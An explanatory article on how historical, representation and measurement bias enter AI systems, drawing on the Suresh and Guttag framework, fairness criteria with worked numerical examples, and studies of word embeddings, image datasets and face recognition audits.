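# How Historical, Representation and Measurement Bias Enter an AI System

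## What does it mean to say that bias enters an AI system at a stage?

Bias in an AI system, in the sense that concerns lawyers and the public, is a pattern of treating some groups of people worse than others, or giving them worse results, without good reason. Most AI systems are built with machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from recorded examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. People tend to blame bias in these systems on "biased data", a phrase that covers several problems. Society may have been unequal when the data was produced, some people may be missing from the data, or the data may be a poor stand-in for what matters. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call these historical, representation and measurement bias, and tie each to a stage in the making of a system.

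They begin with an invented story about two colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model on a hospital's past patient records to detect heart attacks, and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women having heart attacks, so she adds more such records and retrains the model, which then detects heart attacks in women better. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, trains a model on résumés rated by people to predict how suitable a candidate is. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men, so he tries the same fix. He collects many more women's résumés and retrains the model, but its behaviour does not change.

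The extra data helped the medical model because the new hospital records contained information about women's heart attacks that the earlier data lacked. The new ratings did not help the hiring model because they repeated the bias in the old ones. If raters mark down one suitable woman in three, they will mark down about one in three of the next thousand, and the model will only estimate the biased ratings more precisely. The example is invented, so it is not evidence of how often either situation occurs, but it shows that two models can both perform badly for women and that a remedy that works for one may not help the other.

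### Features, labels and what they stand for

A model of this kind is a mathematical function. Its inputs are *features*, recorded facts about a case such as years of experience or a blood pressure reading. During training, each case also has a *label*, the recorded outcome the model must predict, such as "hired", "repaid the loan" or a manager's rating. The training program measures how far the function's predictions fall from the labels and repeatedly adjusts the function's settings to shrink the average gap. Nobody gives the program a separate definition of a good technician. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law that a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

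That can do harm because the label is seldom the quantity we care about. Ability to do a job is a *construct*, a quantity we care about but cannot record directly. A rating is a *proxy* for it, a quantity we record in its place.

The word proxy has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. A feature can also stand in for a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law restricts discrimination. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software estimated which employees would soon quit. The distance between an employee's home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance was also a proxy for race, and Evolv took it out.

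### Error and injustice

In statistics, an estimator's bias is the difference between its average estimate and the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense, even if it treats no one unfairly. AI researchers use the word more broadly. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used text-mining software to sort 6,520 papers by topic and found that in some areas of the field, bias is a parameter that researchers deliberately introduce and tune.

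The moral sense of bias is narrower. Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, count a technology as biased only if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes regular errors with no unfair outcome and unfair outcomes that occur once by accident.

Error and injustice often occur together in data, but either can occur without the other. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides "biased data" into two kinds. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Societal bias is present when the data are representative and accurate but record objectionable social arrangements. In the paper's example, if someone could measure crime perfectly,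 a statistician would find no bias in the data, but the crime rates would still reflect an unjust society, including its choice of which acts to define as crimes.

Barocas and Selbst made a similar distinction from a legal perspective, sorting discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". The problem with Evolv's distance feature was that it predicted well, so it belongs in the second group.

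Measurement bias comes from error, while historical bias comes from injustice that accurate data reflect. Representation bias is usually a sampling error, but even an accurate sample can contain too few members of a small minority for a model to learn much about them.

### From society to a decision

Suresh and Guttag follow an imaginary loan-approval model through its life, and much the same steps recur in any system that scores people.

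The first stage is society as it exists before the lender gathers any data. People already differ in income, occupation and debt, and some of those differences result from how employers and banks treated them or their parents. The team then picks a target population, which might be everyone in the state, past loan applicants, or people with credit cards. Each choice leaves out different people. From that population the team gets a *development sample*, the cases it actually collects and uses. The team can't always choose who is in this sample. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, a lender can observe repayment only among people who received a loan.

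Next the team decides what to record. It might use debt history, number of credit cards, income and occupation as features, and repayment of an earlier loan as the label. It also makes smaller decisions, such as merging detailed job titles into broad groups or filling gaps in a credit history with estimates. The team might use 600 of 1,000 cases for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. It may also test the model on a benchmark, a shared dataset on which developers compare their models. Applicants and lenders may judge the results differently. An applicant fears a false negative, which is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, while a lender may worry more about a false positive, which is a loan to someone who doesn't repay.

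The finished model produces a score between 0 and 1, so somebody has to set a cut-off, and somebody then acts on the result. The people the system now scores are its *use population*, and they may not resemble the development sample. The decisions also change who has money and a credit record, so the next round of data describes a society that those decisions have partly shaped.

To say that bias enters at one of these stages is best read as a causal claim that the harm would have been smaller if the work at that stage had gone differently and everything else had stayed the same. This can be true of more than one stage for the same harm. Suresh and Guttag say that their categories can overlap. In hiring, for example, an employer that turned women away for years has few women in its records, as Barocas and Selbst observe, so past discrimination leaves women underrepresented in the sample.

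### The stages in symbols

The framework's notation also makes it easier to say exactly where a fault lies. X stands for the feature constructs and Y for the label construct, both across the whole target population. Three functions turn these constructs into the dataset, and a fourth is the model. A prime marks a recorded quantity rather than the real one.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hiring story | Bias located here |
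|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | The constructs, across the target population | Skills and experience; suitability for the job | Historical |
| s | Sampling: from the N people in the target population to the n in the development sample | Whose résumés the team has | Representation |
| r | Measurement of features, X → X′ | What a résumé shows of a person's skills | Measurement |
| t | Measurement of labels, Y → Y′ | A rating in place of suitability | Measurement (here, label bias) |
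| f | The learned function, X′ → Y′ | The model's predicted rating | |

The team wants a function from X to Y, where Y is true suitability. Training instead finds the function f that minimizes the average of J(f(x′), y′) over the n cases in the sample, where J is the loss, a penalty for a wrong prediction. That average does not include Y. The sampling function s determined which n people it covers, and r and t determined the numbers recorded for each of them. A model can therefore perform its training task perfectly and still be wrong about Y.

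Historical bias is in the distribution of X or Y, so it would remain even if s included everyone and r and t measured the constructs perfectly. Representation bias is in s, or in the earlier choice of a poor target population. Measurement bias is in r and t. It harms fairness most when r or t works differently for different groups, as t does when raters mark down women. The hiring colleague's mistake was to change s when the fault was in t.

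The notation's weak point is that nobody can observe X or Y. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) had already separated a "construct space" of meaningful but unobservable variables from the space of observed ones. They showed that different fairness methods need different assumptions about how constructs relate to observations and decisions, and asked researchers to state those assumptions openly. Any claim about r or t also needs such assumptions to be stated, because it has to rest partly on knowledge from outside the dataset.

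Four other sources on the list arise after data collection. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones. Learning bias comes from training choices that widen gaps in performance. Evaluation bias comes from testing on data that does not match the population the system is used on, and deployment bias comes from using the system in a way its makers did not plan for.

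### Where the framework came from

Researchers were sorting bias by its origin before the present kind of AI existed. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's article "Bias in Computer Systems" divided it into three types. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes, including the designer's own. Technical bias comes from the design, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system. The article's examples include a voting machine whose ballot text was well above the eye level of short voters, and educational games that rewarded competition and so put children from more cooperative cultures at a disadvantage. None of these systems learned from a sample of people, so the scheme had no category for samples that leave people out. Under technical bias, it did list turning qualities into quantities, which is close to what measurement bias means now.

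*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article by Barocas and Selbst (2016), focuses on data. Their testimony from the year before sets out the steps at which bias can enter. An employer must first define a "good" employee as something measurable. The examples the system learns from may carry the prejudice of earlier assessors or may be a skewed sample. The features may be too coarse, as when an employer uses the name of a university as a proxy for skill. Accurate predictors may also correlate with a protected attribute. Barocas and Selbst wanted to know whether American employment law could deal with unintentional discrimination, so they had less need for general terms for the causes of bias. They still cover both tainted labels and skewed samples, but group them under the single heading of learning by example.

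Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, listed six sources of bias. The 2021 version added learning bias and replaced the first colleague's smile detector with the heart-attack model. It also moved historical bias from a fault in r and t, alongside measurement bias, to the distribution of X and Y. The later placement is better because, by the 2019 version's own definition, historical bias exists even with perfect sampling and feature selection, so it can hardly be a defect of measurement. The new placement also leaves open the possibility of countering historical bias by deliberately uneven sampling.

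The list has become a standard reference. Jarrahi and colleagues found 875 citations of the 2021 paper on Google Scholar by October 2025, but they also found research topics it does not cover well, including those in which bias is a design choice. Other researchers keep the idea of stages but change the categories. According to *Bias by Design?* (2025), a paper on AI in healthcare, bias can originate in the data, in model development or in implementation under most published schemes, which differ in how they name the types of bias and how finely they divide them.

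A recent textbook shows how loosely the labels are applied. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) attribute seven "classical" sources of bias to the framework but then describe eight, omitting evaluation bias and adding labelling and feedback bias. Under the 2021 paper's definitions, an annotator's prejudice would count as measurement bias. The number of categories matters less than whether the ones that concern data identify different faults.

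### Three measures of unequal treatment

Finding a source of unfairness requires a way to detect it, and three criteria are commonly used. *Demographic parity* requires a model to select the same share of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. *Equal opportunity* requires the model to select truly positive members at the same rate in each group. *Equalized odds* also requires the rate of wrongly selecting truly negative members to be the same in each group.

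Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are truly suitable. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' *base rates*. The table compares three models that all treat the men the same way but differ in how they treat the women.

| | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | Total selected | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, under every model | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 of 100 | |
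| Women, model A | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 38 of 100 | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Women, model B | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 45 of 100 | Equal opportunity |
| Women, model C | 15 of 30 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 50 of 100 | Demographic parity |

Model C satisfies demographic parity even though it does no better for women than tossing a coin for each application. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in another, which can easily happen when a developer has little data on the second group.

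No useful model could satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds here. In a group with base rate p, the share of people the model selects is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR (true positive rate) is the rate at which it selects suitable people and FPR (false positive rate) is the rate at which it selects unsuitable people. If TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, as equalized odds requires, the shares selected differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. For model A that is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points, the gap between 50% and 38%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would make it worthless. Mitchell and colleagues list this among several similar impossibility results.

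Equal opportunity and equalized odds are also difficult to check because they are defined using Y, and an auditor usually has only Y′. Suppose raters recorded only 20 of the 30 suitable women as suitable, and a model selects 16 of those 20 and none of the other ten. Based on the ratings, the model selects 80% of suitable women, the same rate as for the men, but it actually selects 16 of 30, or 53%.

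Demographic parity does not use the label, so bad labels cannot distort the check. Mitchell and colleagues give this as one reason someone might prefer it. Another reason is the belief that a gap in base rates is unfair even when it is recorded correctly. Model A meets both criteria that depend on true suitability but still selects 38 women for every 50 men. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on why fewer of the women were suitable.

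## How can accurate data about an unequal society produce a harmful system?

Suppose the counts in that example are correct. The team has every applicant's résumé, the raters made no mistakes, and 50 of the 100 men can do the job but only 30 of the 100 women can. The gap may exist because the local college spent years steering girls away from laboratory courses. A model trained on these data will correctly learn that fewer of the women are suitable, and what the college did will disadvantage the women a second time.

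Accurate data can still carry historical bias, which Suresh and Guttag (2019) locate in the distribution of X or Y rather than in sampling or measurement. They describe it as "a normative concern with the world as it is". Nothing in a dataset marks a gap as unjust, so recognising historical bias requires knowing how discrimination has worked in that field over time.

### From a social pattern to a prediction

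Suppose a lender knows exactly how much everyone in a town earns and whether each person would repay a loan. In both group A and group B, 80% of people with high incomes would repay, and 50% of people with low incomes would. But employers in the town have long kept group B out of the better jobs, so 70% of group A have a high income, compared with 40% of group B.

The employers' behaviour has produced a correlation between group and repayment. Group B repays less often than group A, 62% against 71%, entirely because it has fewer high earners. A model trained on income alone gives every high earner a score of 0.8 and every low earner 0.5, and both scores exactly match the actual repayment rates. The lender then approves everyone who scores above 0.6.

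| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, so approved | 70 | 40 |
| Would repay | 71 | 62 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 56 | 32 |
| Would repay but get no loan | 15 | 30 |

The model is not given anyone's group, yet a 9-point gap in repayment becomes a 30-point gap in approvals because the cut-off turns a difference in odds into a yes or a no. The lender also fails equal opportunity, since it approves 79% of the people in group A who would repay and 52% of those in group B. Ten times as many records would give the same two scores and the same gap, which is why Suresh and Guttag expect more data to do little about historical bias.

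A refused loan is an *allocative harm*, meaning that someone goes without a resource or an opportunity. A system can also cause *representational harm* by stereotyping or stigmatising a group, even if nobody loses a loan or a job over it. Suresh and Guttag associate historical bias mainly with representational harm and give an example from language.

### A century of stereotypes in word embeddings

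A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that words with related meanings lie close together. The vector for France is near those for Austria and Italy. A computer learns these vectors from a large body of text, and developers have used them to build translation, speech recognition and chatbot systems.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used embeddings to study the past. They took nine that other researchers had trained, each on books and other texts from a single decade of the twentieth century, and one trained on Google News. For each occupation, they measured the distance from its vector to the average vector of words such as "she" and "female", and to the average vector of the male equivalents. They used the difference between the two distances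 to measure which gender the job was associated with in the texts, and how strongly. They then compared this difference with the share of women in that job according to the US census.

In the Google News embedding, the share of women in an occupation in 2015 accounted for about half the variation in the gender measure (r² = 0.499). The relationship was weaker in the older texts but held in every decade from 1910 to 1990. As more women entered these occupations in the second half of the century, the average lean towards men shrank.

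The adjectives closest to women also changed, from words such as "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910 to words such as "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. For a set of common Asian surnames, they changed from "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" to "inhibited", "passive" and "complacent". Because embeddings are noisy, Garg and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from single words and rely more on large shifts. The largest shift between neighbouring decades in the adjectives for women came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Garg and colleagues also note that what people published in 1910 may not match what most people thought.

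The text behind the embeddings carried a stereotype as well as the real division of labour. In each of the nine decades, even jobs with equal numbers of men and women sat closer to the male words. Garg and colleagues also had ratings from online workers of how "male" or "female" each occupation seemed. After they removed what the census shares could explain from both the ratings and the Google News measure, the remainders still correlated at 0.81.

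Text is also an imperfect record of a society's inequality. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used a similar measure on Wikipedia in 82 languages and on web pages in 75 to test how closely each language associates men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. The stereotypes were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries, which would be surprising if language simply recorded how unequal a society is.

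Whether such text is "accurate" therefore depends on how a team uses it. Google News is an accurate sample of how people write, stereotypes included, which is presumably why Suresh and Guttag classify embeddings under historical bias. If a team treats it as a record of who does which job, it also has a measurement problem. The associations persist in technology developed since 2018. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of how language models divide parental duties, cites a test in which ChatGPT had to replace gender-neutral pronouns with "he" or "she" and tended to use "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses.

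### Should the output match the world?

In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Suresh and Guttag asked in 2019 what share of the image search results for "CEO" should show women, and noted that Google had recently changed its results to show a higher proportion.

Image results for "CEO" in which five per cent of the people are women would suit anyone who wants to know what the heads of big companies look like, including a reporter who wants to show how few of them are women. But a girl collecting pictures for a school project would see 19 men for every woman, and might conclude that the job is not for her. It is also unclear which CEOs the results should reflect, because the term includes the heads of small firms and foreign firms, and the share of women among them may be quite different.

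More data could establish what the shares are, but not which shares a search engine should show. Suresh and Guttag would leave that decision to the people with a stake in it, including those the results depict, and they accept that the answer may differ from what a perfectly accurate dataset would show.

Even decisions that look purely technical involve the same kind of judgement. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) traces the problem to Aristotle's idea that justice means treating equals equally. People have countless qualities and are never equal in all of them, so calling two applicants equal requires deciding which qualities should count.

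### Two assumptions about group differences

Friedler and colleagues named two assumptions that people make, often without noticing, when records show a gap between groups. *What you see is what you get* means that the records reflect people's real qualities. Formally, the distance between any two people in the data differs from the distance between their real qualities by no more than a tiny amount, such as 0.01. *We're all equal* means that the groups have almost the same distribution of real qualities, whatever the records show. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) simplified both by dropping the tolerance, so that the first assumes the records are exactly accurate and the second assumes the groups are exactly identical. Both assumptions can hold if the records show no gap, but they contradict each other if the records do show one, as *Towards Equalised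 Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out.

"We're all equal" has two readings. It can be a factual belief that the groups are alike and the records are wrong. It can also be a rule that the decision should treat the groups as if they were alike, because they differ today only through circumstances their members could not control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues cover both readings with one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but anyone looking for the source of a harm needs to keep them separate.

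Suppose again that the ratings mark 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women as suitable, and that the men's ratings are right.

| Assumption | Women who are really suitable | What is wrong with repeating the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | 30 | Nothing |
| We're all equal, as a fact | 50 | The ratings miss 20 suitable women: measurement bias |
| We're all equal, as a rule | 30 | The ratings are right, but the women bear the cost of circumstances they did not choose: historical bias |

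A charge of historical bias thus accepts the record as true and still objects to letting the gap decide who gets the job.

The assumptions also lead to opposite methods. Friedler and colleagues show that if the records are accurate, a developer can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly, and forcing the groups' results to match would be unfair. If the groups are equal but the way they were observed makes them look different, matching their results avoids discrimination, while treating similar records similarly carries the distortion into the results.

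There is a reasonable case for taking records at face value, because some group differences are real and people get hurt when a system ignores them. A patient's sex or race can help a doctor make sense of symptoms, so Suresh and Guttag think it would be inappropriate to require medical predictions to be independent of group. And if two groups differ in how well they perform a task, equalising their results means some people lose out to others who are less skilled. An employer who needs a technician immediately has to know who can already do the work.

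The case for assuming that groups are equal starts with evidence that data sometimes misrepresents people. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the SAT, an American college entrance test, which found that some verbal questions work differently for African American test-takers, so equal scores may not reflect equal ability. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* gives the example of a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime. The group's recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if its real rate is not, and a court that relies on the record may give its members longer sentences.

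The rest of the case is moral. The economist John Roemer argued that people should not suffer for the circumstances of their birth or for bad luck, but should be held responsible for their effort and choices. On this view, people who disagree about equality often disagree about the age by which society should have equalised opportunities. A college that admits students on their achievements so far treats opportunities as already equal, while one that wants applicants from every social class to get in at about the same rate is trying to equalise opportunities at the point of admission.

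Both remain assumptions because nobody can observe the real qualities directly. Many gaps probably reflect a mixture of real differences and distorted observation, and Friedler and colleagues allow for distortion that widens an existing difference. The main practical danger is that people can easily adopt "what you see is what you get" by default. According to *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, a 2021 article that develops their argument, anyone who accepts training data as given implicitly assumes that the data contain no structural bias and that reproducing them would be just.

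### Can an accurate prediction be biased?

A sceptic can object that a correct prediction is not biased, and that calling it biased blames the model for the state of the world. In the statistical sense, such a prediction is indeed unbiased. Suresh and Guttag say they use "bias" mainly because others already do, and "inherited injustice" would describe historical bias just as well.

Even when a forecast is accurate, an institution still has to choose how to act on it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to score job seekers on their prospects. It gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. Those scores may well have been good forecasts. If employers avoid disabled applicants, a disabled person's prospects really are worse. But the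 score then partly predicts how employers will behave, and the applicant loses support because of their behaviour.

Baumann also worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a machine-learning system that helps direct rental assistance. In such a programme, a forecast of hardship can be a reason to offer help. The same accurate prediction could therefore lead to one person losing support and another receiving it, so accuracy alone does not show that a system is harmless.

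The objection is still useful as a warning about what to change. If the lender in the invented town pretended that low earners repay as often as high earners, it would lend to many people who cannot pay it back. When the forecast is right, it usually makes more sense to question the decision based on it, or the hiring practices behind the incomes.

### An unequal world and a distorted record of it

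Some skewed datasets misrepresent the society that their defenders say they reflect. Psychologists have long argued over whether common stereotypes are accurate, and the question is hard to settle because many of the qualities involved, such as intelligence, are hard to measure. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age, which is easy to check. According to the US census, men and women in the workforce do not differ systematically in age.

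The researchers gathered about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sources, and women looked younger than men in every collection of images they examined. For their main set, they searched Google for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had three people judge the gender and age of each face. They then matched 867 categories to census occupations. The census doesn't break down single occupations by both age and gender, so they compared whole industries, a coarser test. In sales, production and services, the women in the workforce were older than the men in every census year they checked, but in Google's images the men looked older.

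A model trained on those pictures would learn something false about the workforce. This is not historical bias in the framework's strict sense, because the fault lies in which people the pictures show (s) or how they show them (r).

For the celebrity photographs in the same study, however, the researchers had people's true ages. The women on the film database IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. Guilbeault and colleagues think that hiring bias and the objectification of women in entertainment probably explain the gap. If so, the photographs accurately record an unequal industry, and a model trained on them would have a historical bias.

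The pictures also seem to affect what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google Images for occupations and uploaded a picture of each, while a control group searched for things like apples and guitars. Everyone then estimated the average age of people in these occupations. Compared with the control group, participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. The experiment randomly assigned participants to the two search tasks, but they chose their own pictures, so whether they uploaded a woman or a man was not random.

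Language models also show this pattern. In GPT-2 Large, an early model from OpenAI, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (r = 0.87), and eight other models gave similar results. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. When ChatGPT scored résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women, although young women scored higher than young men. An unequal workforce cannot by itself explain why the women in the résumés were younger, because the census shows no such age gap.

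## When does under-representation in the data harm the people left out?

If online pictures make working women look too young, one possible reason is that photographs of older women are missing, which would be representation bias. Suresh and Guttag say this bias occurs when the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then works badly for some of the people it is used on. Both conditions matter because a group can be scarce in the data without being harmed. In some experiments, removing a group's records changed a model's results very little.

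Under-representation can make a model less accurate for a group in two ways. If there are too few examples of the group, the model makes more mistakes about its members. If people are missing in a way that depends on their outcome, for instance because a clinic rarely sees anyone healthy, the model learns the wrong base rate for the group and tends to err in one direction. Collecting more data in the same way will reduce the first problem but not the second.

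### How people go missing

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways a group can become under-represented. First, a team may choose a target population that differs from the people the system will be used on. Data on Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and data on Boston from 30 years ago may not represent Boston today. Second, the group may be a small minority even in a well-chosen target population. Perhaps 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 in a medical dataset are pregnant, so even a perfect sample of 8,000 contains only about 400 pregnant people. Third, the sampling may be uneven, as when a hospital has data on an infectious disease only for people whom doctors thought ill enough to screen.

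In the pregnancy example, the problem is only that the data include too few pregnant patients. The screening data also overstate how common the condition is, because the people who never came in were mostly healthier. A dataset from the wrong city can have either problem.

### How errors fall as data grows

Suppose a model's error rate for a group is 0.05 + 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group.

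| Examples from the group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 |

A team with 10,000 examples of one group and 400 of another will get error rates of 0.06 and 0.10. If it tests the model on people in the same proportions, the average error is about 0.062, which barely reflects the smaller group's higher rate. Adding 1,200 records to the smaller group would cut its error from 0.10 to 0.075, while adding them to the larger group would cut its error by less than 0.001. For both groups, halving the part of the error above 0.05 takes four times the data, and no amount of data brings the error below 0.05.

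Real learning curves often have this shape. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) model each group's error as αn^(−β) + δ, where α sets the size of the avoidable error, β sets how fast it shrinks, and δ is the floor. The example above uses α = 1, β = ½ and δ = 0.05 for both groups, but in practice each group has its own values. If the smaller group's floor were 0.08, its error would still be 0.09 with 10,000 examples, and a gap of three percentage points would remain however much data the team collected.

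The example also makes the simplifying assumption that a group's error depends only on its own records, but models can apply what they learn from one group to another. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, the errors of both groups rose because each model had less data to learn from. A shortage of records therefore harms a group most when its pattern differs from the majority's. If the same symptoms mean the same thing in both groups, 400 records may be enough.

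### Why a gap can survive more data

Chen and colleagues split a gap in error rates into parts due to bias, variance and noise, using "bias" in a narrow technical sense. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and letting the models vote on every case. *Variance* is the error that arises because individual models stray from the vote. *Bias* is the error that arises because the vote differs from the best prediction anyone could make from the recorded features. *Noise* is the error that even this best prediction makes, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. For groups 0 and 1, the gap is

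|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V are each group's noise, bias and variance. More records mainly shrink the variance. A large difference in bias calls for a more flexible model, and a large difference in noise calls for new features. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, no model can equalise their errors unless the team records something new or accepts predictions worse than the best available.

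They tried this on three datasets and got a different result on each. In the first, a model predicted the star ratings of book reviews from their text. Its mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. They estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

In the second, models predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. But Chen and colleagues estimated that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about four percentage points in false negative rates and eight in false positive rates. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, possibly because the recorded features predict men's pay in these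 jobs better than women's. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than data on more people.

The third dataset held clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients, which a model used to predict who would die in hospital. The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while White patients made up 71%. A group's share of a dataset is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to how well a model will perform for that group.

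Chen and colleagues measure all these errors against the recorded outcome, Y′, and deliberately set aside historical bias in the labels. A falling error curve is therefore not reassuring if the labels are prejudiced ratings, like those in the hiring story. Suresh and Guttag point out that any attempt to repair s assumes that r and t are acceptable.

### Bridegrooms and members of parliament

Much of the early evidence came from photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) identified the country of origin of as many of its pictures as they could. About 45% of those came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They could also place about two million of the nine million pictures in Open Images,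 a newer collection, and 32% of those came from the United States.

The Google researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and came from a community they identified with. They then ran the pictures through two existing classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images. Both were far less likely to recognise the Hyderabad bridegrooms than the bridegrooms in the standard test images. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them as chain mail, a kind of armour. In a second test, on web photographs sorted by country, the Open Images classifier recognised American grooms with high confidence, while its scores for grooms in Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other labels, the scores hardly differed between countries.

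Shankar and colleagues did not retrain either model on Indian photographs, so they did not show that adding such photographs would have solved the problem. Some of their test pictures came from search tools that rely on image classifiers, and those classifiers may have filtered out the hardest cases.

Which of the three routes led to under-representation in ImageNet depends on what the dataset was for. Suresh and Guttag treat all natural images as its target population, which makes the problem one of uneven sampling. Shankar and colleagues blame the later habit of using such datasets for purposes their makers did not have in mind, which is closer to using Boston's data in Indianapolis.

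A year later, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker.

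| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall accuracy of the three systems, between 88% and 94%, would have hidden most of this. The benchmarks of the time would have hidden it too, which is a case of evaluation bias. Buolamwini and Gebru found that darker-skinned women were 7.4% of the people in one benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% in another, IJB-A, which the US government had developed to be geographically diverse. If a system fails on a third of a group that makes up 4.4% of a benchmark, its average error rises by only about 1.5 percentage points.

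The companies had not disclosed their training data, so we can only infer that darker-skinned women were scarce in it. Poor photographs, which would be a fault in r, could also explain the errors, because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's software still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Skin colour can't be the whole explanation either, since Face++ did best on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of displaying gender that the training data lacked.

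### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition is a different task, in which software scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score passes a cut-off. A false positive is a match between photographs of different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. A false negative may only mean a second attempt at unlocking a phone, but a false positive in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

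The most extensive audits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2019 it tested algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and found that groups differed much more in false positives than in false negatives.

The software has since become far more accurate, but large gaps between groups remain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the error rate on one of NIST's standard tests fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Among the ten best systems in March 2025, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The top system wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once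 in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that demographic disparities persisted in NIST's results of September 2026.

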